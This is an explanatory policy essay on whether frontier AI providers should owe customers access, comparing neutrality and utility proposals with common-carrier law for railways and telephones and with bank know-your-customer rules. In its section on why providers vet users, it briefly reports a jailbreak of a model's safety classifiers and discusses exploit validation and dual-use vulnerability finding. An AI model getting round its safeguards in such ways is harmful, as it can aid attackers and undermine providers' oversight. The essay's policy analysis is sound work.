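# Should frontier AI providers owe everyone access, with vetting for dangerous capabilities?

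## What does it mean to owe someone access to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. People use them to write software, summarise documents, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead in the United States, and notes that the benchmark for "frontier" moves as the most advanced models improve. A provider is a company that runs a frontier model and sells or gives others access to it. For now, providers mostly decide for themselves who may use their models and on what terms.

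Long ago, railways, telephone companies and inns had to start serving all customers on fair terms. A transport or communication business with that obligation is called a common carrier. Banks have a different obligation, which is to verify who their customers are and examine risky ones more closely. Writers on AI policy have proposed one of these obligations, or a mix of the two, for AI providers. "Access" can mean at least four things, and a law could guarantee any one of them without the others, so it isn't obvious what customers would gain.

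### How people reach a frontier model

Training a model produces its weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary specialised computers can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who can.

Most individuals use AI models through a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Software companies use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and get answers back. A startup with a coding assistant or a medical diagnostics tool typically uses an API because building its own model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. A firm can also get access through a cloud reseller. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification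 Program* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms alongside Anthropic's own app and API. It also lists coding tools and other apps that third parties have built on Claude, and people who use those apps may never deal with Anthropic.

A provider can switch off every one of these routes, and on 12 June 2026 Anthropic did. The US government, citing national security, had directed it to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. People who had bought through Amazon lost them too. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, carried Amazon's notice that the revocation covered all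 users in all regions. (The outage tracker behind IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) logged the event as "Minor". Anthropic was selling Fable models again by October.)

Buying through a reseller does not protect a customer from the provider's decision. The provider's conditions also still apply. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells buyers of the later Fable 5.1 that Anthropic's extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the model is offered. A provider can also restrict its customers' customers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had curtailed the use of Cursor, an independent coding tool that runs partly on Claude, by xAI, a rival AI company and Cursor customer.

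Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take back copies that customers already have, so a duty to serve would add little. But developers of popular open-weight families such as Meta's Llama ask heavy users to sign licences, and Ramzanali and Rajan observe that a developer could in theory write discriminatory terms into them. Many users also lack the money to run the largest models. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, gives the example of the largest Llama 3 model, where people have the weights but often cannot afford the computing power to do anything useful with them. A firm in that position will probably rent a copy from a hosting company, and will then again depend on a supplier that can close its account.

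### One firm, four kinds of access

A twelve-person firm might sell a code-review tool to other software companies. Its program would send their code to a frontier model through the API and turn the answers into a report.

The firm first needs a working account. A duty to serve would protect this by legally obliging the provider to accept any customer who meets published, reasonable conditions, such as paying the bill and obeying the law. Providers' own terms give them far more discretion. For example, Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate a customer's access even if it only suspects a violation.

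A provider can cut off a customer for reasons other than suspected misuse. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a coding-tool company with about $100 million in annualised revenue. Less than a month later, Ramzanali and Rajan recount, Anthropic gave Windsurf notice that its access to Claude 3 Sonnet models through the API would end within five days. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. The harm was partly temporary, since the sale to OpenAI never closed and Windsurf's default model was based on Claude by the time Ramzanali and Rajan were writing, but a twelve-person firm might not have survived that long.

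Even if our firm's account stays open, the firm still has to compete with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. A provider could answer the firm's requests more slowly than its own tool's, charge the firm more, or give it a worse service, and the firm might never learn why its product was slow. Lawyers call this unjust discrimination when the provider has no legally accepted reason for it. A neutrality rule would bar providers from favouring their own products or disadvantaging customers who compete with them. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's version, providers would have to treat "similarly situated" users alike in access, speed, cost and quality. They could still charge more for a premium tier, and the rule would have exceptions for things like unlawful activity and security risks. Ramzanali and Wheeler would also stop providers from using customers' data to build copycat products.

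A neutrality rule mostly doesn't include a duty to serve. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June, it treated its customers alike, but they all lost the model. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule also binds only providers that offer an API to outsiders, so a company that kept its best model entirely internal would owe our firm nothing. The rule does help in a case like Windsurf's, where the provider keeps serving everyone else.

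Equal treatment also doesn't limit the price. Providers charge API customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and a code-review tool uses many tokens because it has to submit whole programs. If the price doubles for everyone, the firm selling the tool still gets equal terms but may go out of business. The proposal in the blog essay *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026) would allow this. Providers could charge whatever the market will bear, but paying customers could use the outputs for any lawful purpose, including distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The essay predicts that token prices would rise at first, since providers would no longer want to sell below cost to customers who might use the output to build a rival.

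In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), Matt Huber and Holly Buck argue that the state could force large AI systems to provide reasonable rates as well as access. *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), a primer by the legal scholar Sitaraman, lists preventing high prices and spreading universal access among the historical goals of utility law. Two people who both say that AI should be "a utility" may therefore have quite different laws in mind, and our firm should ask which one is meant before it signs the petition.

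Access also depends on more than price. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides practical access into resourcing (computing power, or the per-token bill), technical usability (whether there is an interface people can work with) and utility (whether the model does what they need, for instance in their language). Our firm has engineers and works in English, so the bill is what matters to it. A village school might be held back by any of the three. Solaiman also points out that expense keeps out some harmful users as well as some researchers.

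The fourth kind of access concerns what the model will do once the firm can use it. Providers train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests. They also run safeguard classifiers, automated filters that block or reroute requests they score as dangerous. These filters can be separated from the model. AWS (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a model for general sale with safety classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without them, for a small group of customers.

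Our firm wants its reports to prove that a flaw is real, so it needs the model to build a working attack against it, a step known as exploit validation. Anthropic lets all users review code for security and look for flaws in their own programs, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. The firm has general access, meaning whatever any ordinary customer can use without proving a special need or status. It wants vetted access, which opens restricted capabilities only to customers who pass checks on their identity and purpose. OpenAI tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access after granting it. Both companies also limit ordinary approval to a customer's internal security work, but the firm wants to put the model with relaxed restrictions inside a product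 it sells. As of October 2026, Anthropic was taking expressions of interest for such products but not yet reviewing applications.

### Why providers look at who is asking

Most goods that a common carrier moved were harmless in anyone's hands, and people could often spot the dangerous ones by looking. Requests to an AI model are harder to judge because the same capability can be used to protect or to harm, a problem known as dual use. The standard example is finding flaws in software.

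OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". If a model responds with a list of weak points, the program's owner can use it to fix them, while an attacker who has stolen the code, or downloaded it because it is public, can use the same list to decide where to break in. The wording of the request and the useful answer are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the code belongs to the person asking, which the model can't tell from the text.

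This ambiguity underlay the June shutdown. The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which the company called the sort of work that defenders do every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder reading, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a request to fix flaws is also a request to find them.

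If a provider refused every request that could serve either cyber attack or defence, defenders would go without help while capable attackers turned to stolen models or to open-weight models a little behind the frontier. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders a head start, calls the result an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow more exposed because their adversaries have tools that they lack. If the provider answered every such request, it would help attackers too. It therefore has to decide using information from outside the request, above all who sent it. OpenAI made a similar point in an announcement quoted by TechRound, saying that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the trust signals around that user.

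Banks already collect such information under a duty called know your customer (KYC), which requires them to identify customers, understand what they do and watch for suspicious activity. In an example from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, similar checks for AI might let a genuine security firm use a model to search a bank's systems for holes so that the bank can close them, but refuse an unknown entity based in North Korea. BlueDot also concedes that the checks cost money and tie a verified name to conversations that may be very private.

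Many customers fall between the genuine firm and the North Korean entity, and little is known about them. Our twelve people are in this group. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests matching access to risk. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to moderate-risk ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few users. In its worked example of a potentially high-risk system, security companies and software suppliers may get controlled access, while small businesses and the general public are restricted. They are restricted because they rank low on how well they could secure the tool and how much depends on their defences, not because anyone suspects them of wrongdoing.

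### Four answers

Providers could keep choosing their own customers, as most companies do, within ordinary contract and competition law. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan expressed this view when he said of the Windsurf affair that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (quoted in Ramzanali and Rajan).

Neutrality or utility rules would take away part of that choice by requiring equal terms for similar customers and, in the stronger versions, reasonable prices. Ramzanali, Rajan and Wheeler argue for neutrality, Huber and Buck want utility regulation, and Sitaraman sets out how utility regulation's tools might apply to AI.

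Alternatively, the government could decide who may use the strongest models, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two of them. The think tank Third Way comes closest to advocating this, but its *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting of which models may be sold and leaves open who may buy them.

The combined rule would give everyone a right to general access and reserve vetting for capabilities that could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Daybreak* announcement says frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Both it and *Asymmetry by Design* favour roughly similar tiers, but would leave developers to choose whether to offer them, without giving customers a right to access.

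## What did common carriers owe the public, and when could they refuse?

The right of access in the combined rule comes from a duty that English judges were enforcing against innkeepers and carriers by the seventeenth century. A carrier had to accept customers who could pay and had a lawful purpose, and much of the case law concerns what else might justify a refusal. Two American industries now have versions of this duty that resemble the proposals for AI. Railways must carry toxic chemicals they would rather not carry, and telephone companies must serve the public while checking who their customers are.

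### Where the duty came from

In medieval England, the royal courts gave people little help against a tradesman who botched a job unless the two had a sealed contract. That began to change in 1348, when the King's Bench held a ferryman liable for overloading his boat so that a customer's mare died. Judges gradually came to reason that anyone who offered a service to the public had promised to do it with care, even if he had promised nothing to the particular customer. According to Ray's *Off the Rails*, a 2024 history of the doctrine, surgeons, tailors and the farriers who shod horses all practised "public callings" in this sense. It is unclear how many of them also had to take every customer, but by the nineteenth century only innkeepers and carriers did.

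Lawyers often cite *Lane v. Cotton* (1701) for the duty to serve, but it is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The case concerned a letter containing eight government notes that went missing in the post. Chief Justice Holt wrote that anyone who sets up in a public line of work must serve the public "to the utmost extent of that employment", but he was dissenting. Ray describes the postmaster as liable, but Holt's three colleagues decided the other way. Nobody in the case had refused to serve anyone, and the legal scholar Thomas Nachbar argues that Holt confused the duty to serve with the separate duty to take care.

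The duty didn't depend on Holt, though. An English court had held a carrier liable for refusing goods in 1694. Blackstone gave a narrower version in the 1760s in his *Commentaries*, the standard account of English law. He wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign has agreed to take in everyone who travels that way, and owes damages if he refuses a traveller "without good reason".

Judges justified the innkeeper's duty to admit travellers by their need for shelter. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had turned away a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. Judge Coleridge answered that travellers most need to get in when the hour is late and the road is bad. The reason carriers had the same duty is less clear. Ray found no case that explains it, and suggests that judges may have got used to treating carriers and innkeepers together.

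Monopoly was a separate justification for imposing public duties on a business. Parliament had let only the London Dock Company store certain imported wines, and in *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810) the court held that the company therefore had to charge reasonable rates. If the Crown licensed other warehouses, the obligation might end. Both justifications applied to railways, because they offered to carry for everyone and had used the state's power to take land for their lines.

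*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) extended the second idea to businesses with no such privilege. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain elevators and agreed on prices from year to year, and Illinois capped what they could charge. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap, holding that people who put property "to a use in which the public has an interest" must accept public control to the extent of that interest. Justice Field objected in dissent that this would put almost any business at a legislature's mercy. Ray also thinks the doctrine went wrong here, and would apply it only to carriers and innkeepers who offer to serve everyone and to companies that use a government franchise, not to businesses that only have market power.

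The facts of *Munn* are the best answer to that. Western grain had to pass through those elevators on its way to market, and a farmer facing nine colluding firms was hardly better off than a wine merchant facing one licensed dock. (Whether AI providers control a comparable gateway depends on evidence about their market.)

Congress put the duty into a statute for railways with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Small shippers had complained about secret rebates for large ones, and about short trips that cost more than long ones on the same line. The Act required every charge to be reasonable and just. It banned unjust discrimination, which it defined as charging one customer more than another for a like service in substantially similar circumstances. Railways also had to publish their rates and stick to them. The Act created a regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), but Congress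 didn't give it the power to set maximum rates until 1906.

Congress extended this regime to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910, and the Communications Act of 1934 put them under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 201 of that Act requires carriers to provide service "upon reasonable request" and outlaws unjust or unreasonable charges and practices. Because Section 202 forbids only unjust or unreasonable discrimination, a carrier may treat two customers differently if it has a reason that the regulator accepts.

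The 1934 Act defines a common carrier circularly, as "any person engaged as a common carrier for hire", so a federal appeals court had to supply a test in *NARUC v. FCC* (1976). The FCC had opened radio frequencies to firms selling dispatch services to businesses with vehicle fleets, and had declined to treat those firms as common carriers. State utility regulators sued. The court asked whether any law compelled a firm to serve all users alike and, if not, whether the nature of its business suggested that it would hold itself out to do so anyway. A specialised firm could still qualify if it took everyone who had a use for its service. But a firm was not a common carrier if it made "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal". The court let the FCC's decision on the dispatch firms stand.

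Under this test, a firm can avoid the duty to take all customers by picking its customers, which is what the duty would forbid. Only a legislature or regulator can prevent this, by imposing the duty on firms that never offered to serve everyone.

### What a carrier owed its customers

A common carrier had to accept all customers, but only for the service it offered, so a carrier of parcels didn't have to start carrying cattle. It had to take a customer's parcels even if the customer could easily have gone elsewhere. In the Illinois Circuit Court's *Marshall Field & Co. v. Becklenberg* (1905), a Chicago express company argued that other carriers were available, and the court replied that those carriers could then refuse on the same grounds. The court also rejected the company's defense that its drivers would all strike if it accepted the goods. A customer wrongly refused could sue for damages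 without relying on a statute, and one who shipped regularly could ask for an injunction, a court order to keep carrying.

Carriers had to charge a reasonable price. At first a customer could challenge a charge in court after the fact, and later a commission could cap it in advance. A carrier could still expect to cover its costs and earn a return.

The ban on unjust discrimination applied to terms as well as prices. Two customers shipping similar goods between the same places should get the same rate and quality of service, but carriers could charge more for faster service.

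Published terms made the other obligations enforceable, because a shipper can't tell that a rival has a better deal if all deals are secret. Courts enforced published rates strictly, and in 1915 the Supreme Court held that a passenger whom a ticket agent had undercharged still owed the railway the difference. Congress has since loosened the rule. Railways have been free to sign confidential contracts since 1980, but they must still disclose their common-carrier rates to anyone who asks.

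Finally, a carrier with a monopoly couldn't simply stop serving the public. In *Allnutt*, Lord Ellenborough concluded that the dock company had to keep its warehouses open to the wine trade, rather than put them to some other use, as long as merchants had nowhere else to go. Since 1920 a railway has needed a regulator's permission to abandon a line. In 1943 Congress made a similar rule for telephone and telegraph companies, requiring the FCC to consider whether the public would suffer before a company discontinued a service.

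### Good reasons to turn someone away

A full inn could refuse a guest, and by 1680 an English court was comparing a carrier with no room to a full inn. This rule was too crude for railways, which might be short of wagons for months, so the law turned to how they divided the available wagons among shippers.

The clearest rules came from coal shipping. When wagons ran short, railways gave each mine a share according to its capacity. The Illinois Central didn't count the wagons that mines filled with coal for its own engines, so mines that sold fuel to the railway got extra wagons and could outship their rivals. The ICC ordered the railway to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. In 1920 Congress required railways to rate mines fairly during a shortage and count every wagon against a mine's share, including those filled with the railway's own fuel. Modern law is looser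 and lets a railway fulfil its reasonable contract commitments before it responds to other requests.

The simplest ground for refusal was non-payment. A carrier had a duty to carry only when the customer offered a suitable price, and it could ask for the money first.

A business could also refuse someone who wanted to use its service for something illegal. An innkeeper could deny a room to a card shark if the circumstances suggested he meant to gamble in it. Most disputes were about evidence, and the business had to show reasonable grounds for its belief.

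Conduct was another ground for refusal. *Chapter XXX Innkeepers*, from an old legal treatise, lists drunk, disorderly or contagious guests among those an innkeeper could refuse. Justice Story went much further in *Jencks v. Coleman* (1835), saying that a steamboat's owners could refuse passengers whose characters were "doubtful or dissolute or suspicious". Jencks was an agent for a stagecoach line, and he had been boarding the boat to recruit passengers in competition with the line that had a contract with its owners. He was not doubtful, dissolute or suspicious in the ordinary sense, but Story let the jury treat his exclusion as a reasonable regulation.

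A duty to serve protects customers only to the extent that someone enforces limits on its exceptions. In 1867, Pennsylvania's highest court accepted separate seating for black passengers as a reasonable regulation, and American railways segregated passengers for decades afterwards while remaining common carriers. States had begun passing laws on equal access to public accommodations in 1865, partly because the common law did so little to prevent this kind of discrimination.

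Finally, a carrier could refuse goods that it had reason to think were dangerous, but it usually had no duty to inspect them. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerine blew up in a San Francisco building used by the express company Wells Fargo while workers were trying to open it. The company hadn't known what was in the crate. The Supreme Court held in 1872 that a carrier need not find out what is in a package unless something about it arouses suspicion.

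### Chlorine by rail

Chlorine is used to purify water and make plastics, but it is also a poison gas, and a ruptured tank car can kill people some distance away. US regulators class it as a toxic inhalation hazard. Around 2009, about 100,000 tank cars of chlorine and ammonia travelled American railways each year, according to an adviser quoted by BLET, the locomotive engineers' union.

US Magnesium, which produces chlorine as a by-product in Utah, asked Union Pacific in January 2009 for rates to four customers in Louisiana and Texas. Union Pacific had carried its chlorine for years but refused to quote rates for these trips. A month later it asked the Surface Transportation Board, the ICC's successor, to rule on how far its duty to carry went. The trips would have covered about 1,900 miles and crossed two "High Threat Urban Areas", cities that security officials consider likely terrorist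 targets, and the four customers could buy chlorine much closer to home. According to the Surface Transportation Board (2009), the railway also pointed out that other government agencies had asked it to find ways to reduce such shipments.

Union Pacific had a serious argument, because it was not trying to stop carrying chlorine altogether and one part of the government was asking it to cut a risk that another part might order it to take. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2009), a specialist blog that followed the case, the railway also argued that the potential liability would normally lead a business to decline the work. Olin, a large chlorine producer, answered that if the big railways could refuse chlorine, it would move by truck and on smaller railways instead, where the risk was higher.

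The Board ruled for US Magnesium, holding that Union Pacific had an "obligation to quote common carrier rates and provide service" (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *USM v UP Oral Arguments*, 2009). It left the danger for the Transportation Security Administration and the Department of Transportation to regulate, which had both told it about their rules for moving such chemicals. A federal appeals court had ruled similarly on nuclear materials in 1979, when it held that railways could not reject a cargo as too dangerous if the shipment met federal safety regulations. The chemical distributors' trade association welcomed the chlorine ruling in a statement carried by Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009). It argued that the duty exists precisely for customers whom a railway would otherwise turn down as unprofitable or inconvenient.

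So the railway can't refuse a lawful cargo because it thinks the cargo is too dangerous. Safety agencies decide how it may travel, and the railway must then carry it. This only works because those agencies have already written detailed rules for things like tank cars and routes. It also helps that the railway doesn't have to guess what a customer intends. A few identifiable industrial firms ship chlorine, and the main fear is an accident or an attack along the way.

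In May 2009, US Magnesium complained that Union Pacific's rates for two other chlorine routes, to Arizona, were unreasonably high, and the Surface Transportation Board agreed in January 2010. The Board still allowed Union Pacific to charge up to 356 and 346 per cent of variable cost, the part of a railway's cost that changes with the amount of traffic. A railway's rates can be challenged only above 180 per cent. In a statement printed by Railway Age, Union Pacific said its prices should reflect the costs and risks of cargo that federal law obliged it to carry. It challenged the ruling in court and lost (FindLaw, *Union Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd., No. 10-1019*, 2010).

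The Board also refused to make the customer pay for precautions that didn't exist yet. Railways were about to spend heavily on positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train before certain kinds of accident. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Finds for USM in Chlorine Rate Dispute* (2010) reports the Board's view that a shipper need not give a railway a return on an investment the railway has not made. Union Pacific also hadn't shown how much of the cost was due to US Magnesium's traffic.

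Liability for accidents mattered more to the railway. Union Pacific tried to use its published terms to make shippers of these chemicals cover its losses from anything not caused by its own negligence or fault. The Board rejected this in 2013, as Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reports. Customers pay a high price for the service, but the railway can't use its standard terms to make them bear the risk of a disaster that isn't its fault. People who live along the line bear the physical danger and have no say in whom the railway serves.

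### Telephone companies that must know their callers

A telephone company has the opposite problem from a railway. One ordinary call is harmless, but the company can't tell from its network which customer is about to place a million fraudulent ones. For a long time the FCC expected carriers to connect calls without judging them. In 2007 it told them that blocking calls was generally an unjust and unreasonable practice under section 201.

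The FCC changed its position because of automated scam calls, which now cost victims an estimated $850 million a year. In 2020 it proposed to treat a company's failure to act against its own customers' illegal calls as unjust and unreasonable, under the same subsection it had used against call blocking. The duty to serve and the duty to screen thus came to rest on the same few words of a 1934 statute, which is about as close as American law comes to a rule combining the two.

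The customer-check rule in force in 2026 dates from an order of December 2020. A company that puts calls onto the network must take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) explains that companies can choose their methods as long as they work. The FCC also advises companies to be careful with services that can place calls in bulk, and says they may need to investigate new customers for those services extensively. The rule covers both traditional carriers and internet telephone companies. To regulate the internet companies, the FCC relies partly on its power over telephone numbers, which doesn't depend on whether a company is a common carrier.

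One enforcement case shows what the vague wording can mean in practice. In 2024 Lingo Telecom carried spoofed calls to New Hampshire voters that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. To settle the case, Lingo agreed to collect business customers' registration records, proof of good standing, physical address and line of business, and evidence that they really traded, such as a website or shopfront.

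Other rules deal with traffic that gets through anyway. In 2023 the FCC required all voice companies to answer requests to trace a suspicious call within 24 hours, and to block illegal traffic once the FCC notifies them of it. They must also know the companies that pass calls to them, so a firm can't avoid responsibility by selling to a reseller that doesn't check its customers. Honest callers have some protection against mistakes. A 2020 order, described in CommLawBlog's *Safe Harbor Order Could Help Carriers Kick Robocalls to the Curb* (2020), gave companies legal protection for blocking calls, but also required them to run a single contact point for complaints about wrongful blocking and to make all reasonable efforts not to block emergency services.

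The FCC wants to go further. On 30 April 2026 it asked for comments on requiring companies to collect a name, physical address, government identification number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to state why they want the service and give the internet address they would call from. The FCC cites banks' anti-money-laundering checks as a good model and asks whether checks should get stricter as risk rises. It proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call, so one careless sign-up could ruin a small company. For now, it has declined to let one company rely on another's checks.

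None of this appears to have become binding by early December 2026. Bode (2026), writing in the technology publication Techdirt in August, still described the identity checks as a plan. The FCC did act on who gets phone numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November the agency voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting American numbers directly, citing scams and espionage. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that internet phone companies must now make national-security certifications before they get direct access to numbers, even if they already had authorisation.

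The identity proposal has met strong opposition, mostly because it would apply to everybody. Liu and Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* that it would collect vast amounts of personal data without stopping the calls. Sood (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* that groups helping survivors of domestic abuse fear some survivors could no longer get or keep a phone safely. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, instead objects because it thinks a fixed checklist would be worse than letting phone companies act on the day-to-day account behaviour they can see.

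ICLE's point seems right about bulk callers, who can be identified from their traffic. It also suggests that the existing rule is a better precedent for AI than the 2026 proposal. Under the existing rule, an ordinary person can buy a prepaid phone with few questions, and heavier checks apply only to those who want the capacity to call thousands of people. The proposal would require an identity check for basic service too, and the first to lose their phones would be people who have the most trouble passing it.

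### Is there one law of common carriage?

Railways must carry dangerous cargo and leave safety to others, while telephone companies must do some of the policing themselves. This difference seems to fit the argument of *Uncommon Carriage* (2024), by the telecommunications law scholar Blake Reid, that no general law of common carriage exists. Legislators and judges treat three separate questions as one: which companies count as carriers, what rules they must follow, and how far the constitutional protection of free speech limits those rules. American law has answered each question differently for telephones, cable television, broadcasting and internet access, depending on the technology and politics of the time. The cable rules, for instance, required operators to carry local television stations, a much narrower duty than serving everyone.

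Reid objects to using the common carrier label to win arguments. Texas and Florida called large social media companies common carriers to defend laws on what those companies could remove. Reid thinks the label gives such laws unearned historical respectability and lets lawmakers skip the hard question of whether the government should be imposing such rules at all.

Several scholars accept at least part of this. Reid quotes Christopher Yoo, who says a coherent definition has "long proven elusive", and Genevieve Lakier, who thinks the doctrine is less clear and stable than people imagine. Lakier still sees in it a real tradition of limiting private gatekeepers' power over speech. Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh see the history as good precedent for new duties on internet platforms. Ray agrees that modern judges are confused but blames *Munn*, and argues that the older law was coherent once you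 separate businesses that offered to serve everyone from those with a state franchise. On that account, social media companies fall into neither group, so the doctrine would not extend to them.

Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) gives the most useful answer for anyone designing a new rule. It examines how companies in transport, communications, energy and other infrastructure excluded people. Sitaraman finds that the duty to serve was never absolute, and that the law regularly paired it with a right to exclude, and sometimes with a duty to exclude. Reid's later article cites a draft, politely but without enthusiasm, as an attempt to "knit together" a historical framework.

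Reid and Sitaraman disagree less than they seem to. Reid argues persuasively that calling a company a common carrier doesn't tell you what it must do. The chlorine and telephone rules are both common carrier rules with partly shared origins, yet they give companies nearly opposite roles in judging danger. Sitaraman argues, also persuasively, that lawmakers who impose a duty to serve repeatedly face the same problem of what exceptions to allow, and that their past solutions are worth copying. Reid advises choosing the companies and the rules separately and in detail. A bill that only declared AI providers to be common carriers would leave courts to work out whether providers could ever withdraw a model, who would decide that a request was too dangerous, and who would pay when that decision was wrong.

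## How do banks vet customers, and who still has a right to an account?

Banks in most countries must decide whether each customer is too risky to serve, and regulators fine them when they let criminals through. In the European Union, most individuals also have a legal right to a basic account. A European bank may therefore have to vet an applicant and also give them an account, as an AI provider would under a rule that combined vetting with a right to access. These duties conflict quite often, usually when applicants have few documents.

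### What a bank does with a new customer

The common rules for vetting bank customers come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing and money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income). FATF can't legislate, so countries write its recommendations into their own laws. A country that lags may be put on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it.

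Suppose our twelve-person code-review firm applies for an account. The bank starts by identifying the firm and confirming the details with a source the firm doesn't control, such as the company register. For an individual applicant, a passport is usually enough.

Next the bank has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Many countries set the ownership threshold at a quarter of the shares. Suppose two founders hold 30 per cent each and a holding company has the other 40. The founders are easy to identify, but the bank must also find out who is behind the holding company. If two people own it equally, each has only 20 per cent of the firm and falls below the threshold, unless the bank learns that one of them actually controls the firm. Launderers can split their ownership in the same way to avoid being identified.

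The bank also asks what the account is for. Our firm expects to receive subscription payments from software companies and to pay salaries and a large API bill. The bank will later compare the account's activity with this answer.

The bank then rates the customer's risk, looking at its line of business, the countries involved, the services it wants and whether anyone has met it in person. For low-risk customers, the bank can simplify the checks, for example by verifying some details after opening the account or updating its records less often. High-risk customers need enhanced checks, such as evidence of where their money came from and a senior manager's approval. Senior foreign politicians always get enhanced checks, because they have unusual opportunities to take bribes.

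After that, the bank watches the account. If our firm received forty round-number transfers from a country where it has no customers, the bank's software should flag them and an employee should review them. An employee who suspects a crime must report it to a government financial intelligence unit. The bank must not tell the customer, since a launderer who knew about the report would move the money. A bank that can't complete its checks must turn the applicant away and consider filing a report. American firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

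FATF calls this the risk-based approach, with light checks for low-risk customers and heavier ones for high-risk customers. Banks have often been more willing to add checks than to drop them, because a regulator may later ask why they were lax with a customer who turned out to be a criminal. In February 2025 FATF amended its first recommendation to counter this tendency. FATF (2025) noted that about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account, and said it wanted more focus on proportionality and simplified measures. Comsure's *FATF’s 2025 implementation of revisions to the FATF Standards* (2025), a consultancy's list of the amendments, shows "proportionate" replacing "commensurate" throughout.

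Supervisors have taken this change as an instruction. In the British Virgin Islands, the Financial Services Commission told firms in *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025) that the risk-based approach can "allow and encourage" simplified checks where they have assessed the risk as lower. FATF followed up with new guidance on financial inclusion (FinDev Gateway, *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures*, 2025). These changes make it easier for a willing bank to accept a customer, but they don't give an individual customer any claim against a bank.

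### India's small accounts

Simplified checks are easier to defend when the account limits the damage a customer can do. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, lets customers do more with an account the better their bank knows them. Its 2016 know-your-customer (KYC) directions created roughly three levels for individuals.

| What the customer provides | Highest balance | Most that can come in per year | Other limits |
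|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph, plus a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer | 50,000 rupees | 100,000 rupees | 10,000 rupees a month out; no money from abroad; 12 months, with a possible 12 more |
| A one-time code sent to the phone linked to Aadhaar, India's national identity number | 100,000 rupees | 200,000 rupees | Full checks due within a year |
| An official identity document that the bank has fully verified | No KYC limit | No KYC limit | Ordinary monitoring |

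A hundred thousand rupees is roughly $1,000. The first kind of account is meant as a temporary way into banking. A labourer with no documents can open one, receive wages and send money home. To keep it for a second year, she has to show that she has applied for an official document. If the bank suspects laundering in the meantime, it must establish her identity properly.

The caps work because launderers need to move large sums. Someone laundering ten million rupees in a year would need a hundred of these accounts, each opened by a different person.

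This idea only partly carries over to AI. A usage cap would hamper someone who wants to generate a million scam messages, much as the American telephone rules single out people who place calls in bulk. It would do little to stop someone who needs one dangerous answer. For that case, a provider would have to limit what the model will do for customers it hasn't checked, rather than how much they can use it.

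### Europe's right to a basic account

The European Union's *Payment Accounts Directive* (2014/92/EU) gives consumers who live legally in the EU the right to open and use a "payment account with basic features". That includes asylum seekers, people with no fixed address, and people who have no residence permit but whom the state can't expel for legal or practical reasons. Consumers don't have to live in the same country as the bank.

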